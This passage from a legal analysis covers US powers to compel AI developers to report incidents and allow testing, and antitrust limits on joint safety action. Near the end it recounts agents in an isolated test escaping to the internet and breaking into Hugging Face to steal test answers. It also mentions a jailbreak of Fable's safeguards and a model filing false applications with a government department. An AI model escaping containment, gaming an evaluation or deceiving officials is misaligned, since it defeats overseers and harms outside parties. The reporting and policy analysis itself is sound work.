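The claim would probably fail because the stated aim was to secure American systems first, which does not depend on what Anthropic or the British testers might say. Delaying access for everyone abroad is different from punishing a company for its opinions. Anthropic's case would be stronger if it found a message showing that officials wanted to stop the institute from publishing embarrassing findings, but no such message is public.

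### Benefits with conditions attached

Officials can also apply pressure by withholding a benefit. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not refuse someone a benefit because he exercised a constitutional right, even if he had no right to the benefit. The Supreme Court applied it in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) to a Texas college that did not renew a teacher's contract after he criticised its governing board. The college could not drop him for what he had said, even though he had no guaranteed job.

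The doctrine leaves a lot of room for bargaining, because the government may decide what it is paying for. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), Congress funded groups fighting HIV only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded program. A condition on how they spent the government's money would have been much easier to defend.

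For AI developers, the line would fall roughly as follows:

| Condition | Likely result |
|---|---|
| An agency buys Larkfield's model and requires reports of incidents that affect its own systems | Lawful, because the condition concerns what the agency is buying |
| The agency also requires reports of incidents at every other customer | Less certain, but probably lawful if the reports are factual, confidential and relevant to security |
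| Officials clear Larkfield's trusted partners only if it stops criticising the administration's AI policy | Unlawful, because the condition punishes speech that has nothing to do with the partners |
| Officials clear the partners only if Larkfield keeps its model from British testers | Unsettled, because a court would first have to decide whether giving testers access is speech |

No public evidence shows that officials attached a condition like these to either request. But they had leverage, because they were approving customers for early access to new models. A developer waiting for that approval has a reason to agree to other requests, even if nobody connects the two.

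### The government's reply

The administration could answer that officials are allowed to state their expectations firmly. *Vullo* confirms that an official may criticise a company, urge it to change and enforce the law against it. If every stern remark by someone with enforcement power counted as a threat, officials could hardly speak to the industries they oversee. Companies would also lose warnings that give them a chance to fix problems before investigators arrive.

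This reply is persuasive for the incidents that prompted the demand. They affected the government directly, because Anthropic's model had sent false applications to one of its departments. The government could lawfully ask what had happened, tell Anthropic to prevent it from happening again and consider whether anyone had broken the law. The Justice Department already treats companies more leniently if they report their own crimes, and courts accept this as an ordinary use of its discretion.

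The government could also defend the British request by pointing out that Congress has given the executive branch broad power over exports of sensitive technology. If the Commerce Department could lawfully have restricted Mythos 5.1, a request to wait was a milder way to reach the same result. It was also easier to reverse, as the administration showed in October. But an informal request leaves no published decision for a court to review, and it lets officials avoid showing that the legal conditions for a restriction were met.

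The reply works less well for the wider demand that all developers report all incidents. "Not optional" describes a legal duty rather than an expectation, and the SI Force has not identified a law that creates that duty. The government may threaten to enforce existing laws, but its powers under them do not create a general duty to report.

Larkfield would probably never get a court to settle the matter. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, companies can generally challenge an agency's action only when it is final and has legal consequences. The government could argue that the SI Force's statement has no legal consequences, and might also argue that the SI Force is not an agency. If a government lawyer told a judge that nobody had to obey the statement, Larkfield would have most of what it wanted. But it would have paid for a lawsuit against officials whose goodwill it needs for contracts,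 export decisions and early warnings.

A cheaper option is to ask the SI Force in writing which law requires a report, which incidents it covers and who may use the contents. Larkfield could then report incidents that affect government systems and state that it is doing so voluntarily. This would not protect it from retaliation, but it would create a record, which could matter a great deal in a case that depends on what officials said and how the company understood them.

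## Existing US powers that can compel a developer

To show that the law requires incident reports, the SI Force would have to name a statute that lets the government compel companies under threat of a penalty. Congress has passed several such statutes for other purposes, such as supplying the military, controlling exports and protecting consumers. In 2026, officials used or threatened to use most of them against Anthropic.

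### Required reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry toward military needs. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony when he needs the information to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks up to a $10,000 fine or a year in prison, and a court can order them to comply. Officials generally may not publish what they learn if the president considers it confidential.

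President Biden relied on this power in Executive Order 14110, his 2023 order on AI. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company had to report:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
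- the results of its red-team tests

Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how powerful they were.

The administration began applying the requirement in January 2024. Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for their tests, which would have made the results hard to compare. That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

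Republican politicians and some business groups objected that Congress had written the Act to get goods produced for national defence, and that Biden was using it to regulate a civilian industry. Commerce could reasonably defend a single survey, because section 705 mentions industry studies and the department had often done them. Indefinite quarterly reports on safety tests look more like regulation. A court might have asked for clearer authorisation from Congress, but none ruled on the question. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule.

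Revoking the order did not repeal section 705, so a president could issue a new demand while the section is in force. Most of the Act has an expiry date, including section 705 but not section 708, which covers joint action by companies. Congress's last long renewal ran until September 30, 2025. Officials still treated the Act as available in February 2026, but Congress may not have extended it as far as December. A developer's lawyer would first check whether section 705 was still in force when the demand was made.

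### The threat to make Anthropic supply its model

Title I of the Act lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before others. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic on February 24, 2026. His department had been using Anthropic's Claude models, and he wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

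At a meeting that day, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

The Act might not have let Hegseth obtain Anthropic's model without the company's two restrictions. Under Commerce's regulations, a company can reject a priority order if it doesn't supply the product or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. The restrictions existed only in Anthropic's contracts, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the department. The department would therefore have been ordering a model that Anthropic already supplied, but on terms it had never offered the department. A court would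 have had to decide whether the restrictions were regular terms of sale. Hegseth never took that question to court because he chose the supply chain label instead.

### The supply chain designation

Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal determinations followed on March 3. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

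Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that Hegseth had used two statutes, each challenged in a different court. The statutes let the department exclude a risky supplier from certain purchases, but not demand information from the supplier or test its products.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | Any person may sabotage or manipulate a product the government uses |
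| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld by 2 votes to 1, September 25, 2026 |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the first designation, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

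The government's conduct helped Anthropic's case. The department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In his alternative threat, Hegseth treated Claude as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The government also dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the department was using it. Its remaining claim was that officials could no longer trust the company.

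Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier and did not have to buy Claude, but ruled that it could not order its contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, including in work unrelated to the military.

The second designation went straight to the appeals court because the 2018 law behind it lets an excluded supplier seek review there within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

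In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised. The decision lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

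Different statutory wording may partly explain why the courts disagreed, since an American company fits "any person" more easily than "adversary". The judges also seem to have had different risks in mind. Anthropic cannot change a model already running on a classified network, but it trains the next version, and the department has to trust it not to build in a refusal. The weakness in the majority's reasoning is that the same is true of every developer, so an agency could make a similar argument against any company that insisted on limits to how officials use its product.

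On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 where it had reversed decisions favouring the executive branch. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Judge Lin's ruling against the wider boycott remains in force.

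### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

Export controls had a faster and broader effect. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

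The letter was an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first writing a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

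Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. The order was about foreigners, but the company could not check users' nationalities in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone worldwide.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others could try to reproduce the result.

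### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b), a regulation that covers exports with an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

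The main legal doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, since the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have introduced the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests they think it lacks that power now. Harvard Law Review treated the question as unsettled.

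Another difficulty is the order's breadth. A risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian intelligence can justify strict controls on certain users, but Lutnick's restriction also covered a hospital in Canada and a Canadian engineer in California. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. Lawfare similarly considered the legal framework at least plausible, unlike the supply chain label.

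In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked Commerce to identify all the authorities it was relying on. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had exceeded the export statutes. The suit would have faced an extra obstacle because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but it can't ask a judge to overturn a decision just because it was unreasonable.

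On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected organisations, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Legion then dropped its lawsuit, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounts. No court had ruled, so Commerce can make the same argument about remote access again.

Anthropic made concessions during those 18 days. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick wrote that the company had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and safeguards, along with staff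 to help with testing. Some of this continued earlier work, and the company described all of it as partnership. Commerce nonetheless obtained a promise of testing before release, which the export statutes give it no power to demand.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. However, it objected to receiving an order whose reasons it had heard only verbally.

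### Incident reports from critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 comes closest to the general reporting duty that the SI Force announced. Covered companies must tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, then have the Justice Department take the company to court.

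These duties begin only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed one in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline and then aimed for May 2026. Fischer and Presta observed in late November that companies still chose what to report, which suggests that no such rule bound developers by then.

The proposal would cover most companies in a critical infrastructure sector unless they were small. A large developer would probably qualify through the information technology sector. It would have to report a theft of model weights if the loss of confidentiality was substantial. If its model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report the breach, but the developer's duty would be less clear because its own systems would be intact. The developer would not have to report that a model had learned to write exploits in a laboratory, or that it had filed false visa applications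 without compromising any system.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC can demand information from a company before any incident occurs. If it is investigating a possible violation of consumer-protection law, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena, for documents, written answers and testimony. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to file reports for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of a violation. In January 2024, it used this power to order Anthropic, OpenAI and three large technology companies to provide information about their investments and partnerships.

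A company can ask the commission to cancel or narrow a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the commission has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Courts usually do, because *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) requires only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand not be too vague, and the information be reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

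In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

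The FTC can use these demands to obtain internal warnings, test results and e-mails that no testing agreement covers. But the demands must be connected to the law the FTC enforces. If a developer has misled customers about safety, the FTC can treat that as deception. Without a misleading statement, it would have to show that the developer's conduct was unfair, meaning that it caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh. A model that helps a foreign army find flaws in radar software may be very dangerous even if the developer's conduct doesn't meet this definition.

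The FTC can also affect what a company sells. In settlements since 2021, it has made several companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Without a settlement, it must prove a violation or get a temporary court order, and either would probably take much longer than Lutnick's 90 minutes.

### A developer that refuses every test

Suppose Larkfield finishes a new model and tells CAISI, the NSA and everyone else that no agency may test it. It has had no security incident and has no government contracts, but it employs foreign engineers and plans to sell abroad. The existing powers could get the government roughly this much:

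| Power | Information | Access for testing | An end to sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Reports, records and testimony, if the section is in force | Doubtful | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | No | Perhaps as a paying customer, if Title I is in force | No |
| Export controls | Records needed to enforce the controls | Only as a condition of a licence | For foreign nationals, and possibly everyone in practice |
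| Incident reporting | None without an incident | No | No |
| FTC demands | Documents, written answers and testimony | Doubtful | Only after a settlement, a proven violation or a court order |
| Supply chain designation | No | No | Only for government purchases and contractors' work on them |

Section 705 and the FTC's powers would be most useful for learning what Larkfield already knows. Officials could probably get the results if its engineers had tested whether the model could attack a power grid. But a demand for existing records would not clearly oblige the engineers to run a test they had avoided. A developer that expects such demands therefore has a reason to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities.

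Officials might argue that the model is property they can inspect under section 705. A judge might let them examine the server, but sending the model thousands of prompts goes well beyond looking, because it uses the company's product and computing power. Larkfield could also insist on a hearing before it complied. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a business must generally have a chance to challenge a demand to inspect its records before being penalized for refusing.

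An agency could instead place a priority order under Title I and test the model as a customer. Before the release, Larkfield could answer that it doesn't yet sell the model. Afterwards it might have to fill the order, but the agency would get the ordinary version with all its safeguards, under terms of service that forbid jailbreaking. CAISI gets much more access from developers that agree to testing.

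The supply chain designation would do Larkfield little harm at first, because it sells nothing to the government. The threat would become serious if Larkfield's customers included defence contractors. The Defense Department might use the appeals court's reasoning to argue that a company that hides its model from testers cannot be trusted.

Export controls would put the most pressure on Larkfield. Commerce could require a licence for foreign access and offer to grant it once CAISI had tested the model. Larkfield could refuse the testing, sell only to Americans and take its foreign engineers off the project, provided it could verify every user's nationality. It could also sue over whether remote access is an export, and might well win. But Anthropic negotiated and had its models back in 18 days, and few developers could afford to keep a new model off the market for as long as a lawsuit would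 take.

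## Joint action by several developers and antitrust law

Larkfield is free to hold back a model while CAISI tests it. But if Larkfield and four rivals agree with each other to hold back their models, they may break antitrust law, even if CAISI asked them to. Antitrust law exists to keep companies competing, so it treats an agreement among rivals much more strictly than a decision one company makes alone.

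### The rule in the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can prosecute violations, which carry fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses.

Almost any business contract restrains trade, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, courts usually find the agreement illegal "per se", which means the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with any benefits to competition.

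Exchanging security information normally falls under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even exchanging prices with competitors is not automatically illegal. A list of hackers' addresses has much less to do with competition than a price list does.

An agreement to delay new models looks more like a limit on output, because customers get new products later. A loose precedent is a case, settled in 1969, in which the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment so that none of them would install it before the others.

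AI developers would have a better motive than the carmakers, but that motive might not help them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap work would be unsafe. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

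### Why an official's approval is not enough

In the 1930s, major oil companies bought up surplus gasoline together to keep prices from falling. They argued that federal officials had known about the program and gone along with it. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that even tacit approval from officials would not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had provided a formal way to get it and they had not used it.

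CAISI's director is in the same position as those officials. A letter from her might help Larkfield show that it had no criminal intent, but would not stop a customer from suing. The rule is sound because without it, any company on good terms with an official could get permission to stop competing.

However, competitors may lobby together. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), five developers can jointly ask Congress for a law that delays all their releases. If Congress passed such a law, the developers would be obeying it and would not need an agreement with each other.

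### The exemption for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has an antitrust exemption that lets companies, for cybersecurity purposes, exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures and help each other prevent or investigate an attack. The exemption does not cover price fixing, boycotts, or the exchange of customer lists or information about future competitive plans.

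The exemption will expire with the rest of the law on December 11 unless Congress extends it.

### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can protect much more than an exchange of information. Congress had extended most of the Act only to September 30, 2026, but section 708 is one of four provisions with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). An agreement under section 708 goes through these steps:

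1. The president finds that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programs. The president can delegate the process, but only to officials whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. The official in charge consults the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman, and gets the Attorney General's approval before starting talks with companies.
3. Officials and companies draft the agreement together. An official chairs the meetings, which are normally open to interested people, and the government keeps a full transcript.
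4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.
5. The companies carry out the agreement while the Justice Department and the FTC monitor it. It lasts five years unless the government renews it.
6. If someone sues, a company can use the agreement as a defence, but it has to prove that it followed the terms.

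The defence also requires that the president or a designee "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement, in the words of 1991 amendments published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

The FTC gives the example of shipping companies that agree to make vessels available to the Defense Department in a military emergency. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, putting an agreement into effect took almost five months. Trump delegated his section 708 powers to two cabinet secretaries in March 2020, and in August the Federal Emergency Management Agency put an agreement into effect for companies that made and distributed masks, drugs and other medical supplies.

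No AI developer is publicly known to have such an agreement, and it is uncertain whether section 708 could cover a delay. Its heading in the U.S. Code refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply", and a delay does the opposite. But the section's text covers agreements that help provide for the national defence, and a president could argue that this includes holding back a powerful hacking tool while utilities fix their software.

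### Joint research and business review letters

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which has no expiry date, reduces the antitrust risk for companies that do research together. Courts must judge their joint venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages.

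Five developers could use this Act to run a shared laboratory that studies jailbreaks. It would not help them delay releases, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict how members market their own products. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that the Act also fits poorly when researchers at two companies need to discuss a new threat immediately and have no formal contract.

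Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions, and both procedures remain available. In a 2014 business review letter, the department told the company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a platform for sharing information about cyber threats.

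A letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the department can change its position. The procedure often takes months, but in 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of getting the information they needed. They could make the same promise to AI developers without a new law.

General guidance is also missing, because the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace the guidelines, according to ProMarket. There is no sign that they had finished a replacement by December.

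### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Neither xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, nor any start-up is a member.

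The forum's members are all companies. They can pass what they learn to CAISI or CISA, but no agency appears to run their exchanges or provide the active supervision that section 708 requires. The exchanges therefore depend on the 2015 exemption and ordinary antitrust rules.

Chinese developers have used distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) on a large scale to copy American models. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

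Antitrust concerns may have limited other work as well. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's systems in 2025, they tested only publicly released models, and the International Center for Law & Economics relays a suggestion that antitrust concerns were the reason. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from rivals, and they may prefer citing the law to admitting distrust.

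### The waiver request and the lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together and improve safety. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss doing this. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. Altman also said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver.

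Altman was right about much of the work, since each developer can test its own models and improve its own safeguards without asking anyone's permission. Evan Miller also finds, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law allows more coordination than the argument over a waiver suggests. But Amodei wanted developers to coordinate their pace, which carries far more legal risk.

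Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

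The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Publicly agreeing with a rival's proposal suggests an agreement more strongly than acting alike does, but each executive could say he was supporting a policy, and *Noerr* protects joint appeals to the government. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown harmed them. Antitrust class actions move slowly, and there is no sign of a ruling by early December.

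A waiver from the Justice Department would not have blocked this lawsuit, because the department can promise only that the government will not sue. Developers would need an act of Congress to protect them from lawsuits by their customers.

The administration has been unsympathetic to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later described the request as "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. This criticism is more persuasive against a broad exemption, which could let the leading developers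 choose a pace that protected their lead, than against an exemption for sharing threat information, which smaller developers could use too.

### A proposed exemption and what experts think of it

In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let developers exchange information about listed AI risks, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would also let them jointly delay or limit a model after notifying the Justice Department, without waiting for its approval.

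Developers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them if their plan was likely to increase the risks overall. Even so, the bill involves much less supervision than section 708. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its introduction. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one point, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

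The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers advised the sponsors. They think agency guidance would help but could not protect companies from private or state lawsuits. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance alone. Several recommended business review letters, and one warned of "a long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies may trade competition for safety at all. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts or say how many answered, so their responses are more useful as arguments than as a poll.

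### Two agreements among five developers

Suppose the AI developer Larkfield and four competitors agree to share signs of attempted model theft. When an intruder uses a stolen password to reach Larkfield's model weights, Larkfield sends the others the intruder's network address and method. The 2015 antitrust exemption covers this sharing while it remains in force.

Distillation is a harder case. A Chinese company might open thousands of accounts under false names and send millions of ordinary questions. If the company breaks only consumer terms of service, the 2015 law may not cover sharing information about it. The sharing would probably still be lawful under the rule of reason if the five developers exchanged only what they needed to recognise the accounts, such as network origins and patterns of questions.

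The five developers should not agree among themselves to cut off a suspected customer, because a court might see that as a boycott. Each can receive the warning and decide for itself. They should also keep prices, customer lists and release plans out of the exchange.

Now suppose the five agree that none will release a new model until CAISI has finished testing it. This would limit when customers can buy competing products, so a court might condemn the agreement per se. The developers could argue for the rule of reason because the agreement supports testing, but *Professional Engineers* would make a safety defence difficult, and CAISI's request would not protect them.

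| Protection | In force in early December 2026? | Sharing signs of theft | Delaying releases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 information-sharing law | Yes, until December 11 unless Congress extends it | Covers break-ins, but perhaps not distillation | No |
| Section 708 | Yes | Possible, but slow | Possible, if the government approves and supervises it |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Yes | Only within a joint research project | No |
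| Business review letter | Yes | Reduces the risk of a Justice Department case | The same, but the department may refuse to approve |

CAISI could get most of what it wants without an agreement among the five developers. It could ask each one separately to wait, and could keep their answers confidential. Larkfield could then use its own testing agreement with CAISI to promise a delay. Larkfield should not make that promise conditional on its rivals doing the same, because a set of such promises could look like the forbidden agreement, with CAISI as the go-between.

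This method works only if Larkfield is willing to wait while a competitor may be about to release. Developers want a joint agreement because they fear losing customers to a competitor that releases first. If the government wants all five to wait, it can use section 708's slow procedure, or Congress can require the delay by law.

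## Arrangements in Britain, the European Union, California and New York

Congress has not required developers to submit models for testing or report AI incidents, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. Britain has no such law, so its government depends on developers' consent, much as CAISI does.

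A breach in July 2026 is a useful test of all four arrangements. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents had done it. As Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. Staff had switched off the filters that block high-risk hacking and put the models in an isolated environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

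### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so ministers could move, rename or close it without asking Parliament. The web page with its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although a reorganisation has produced a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

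A British minister needs less legal authority to cooperate with a company than the head of a US agency does. Government departments can generally do what any private person may lawfully do, including making agreements, if Parliament has voted the money and no statute forbids it. But they can't use this freedom to take something from an unwilling company. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), a court held that the king's messengers had trespassed when they searched a writer's house and took his papers on a minister's warrant, because no law allowed the warrant. The AI Security Institute would similarly need an Act of Parliament to force a company to hand over an unreleased model.

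In 2025 the British government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They cover the use of AI in public services as well as security, and they aren't legally binding. The detailed terms of testers' access to particular models are mostly confidential.

The institute has used this access to test models before their release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which takes the figure from the government's own annual report. Non-profits around the world also use the institute's testing software.

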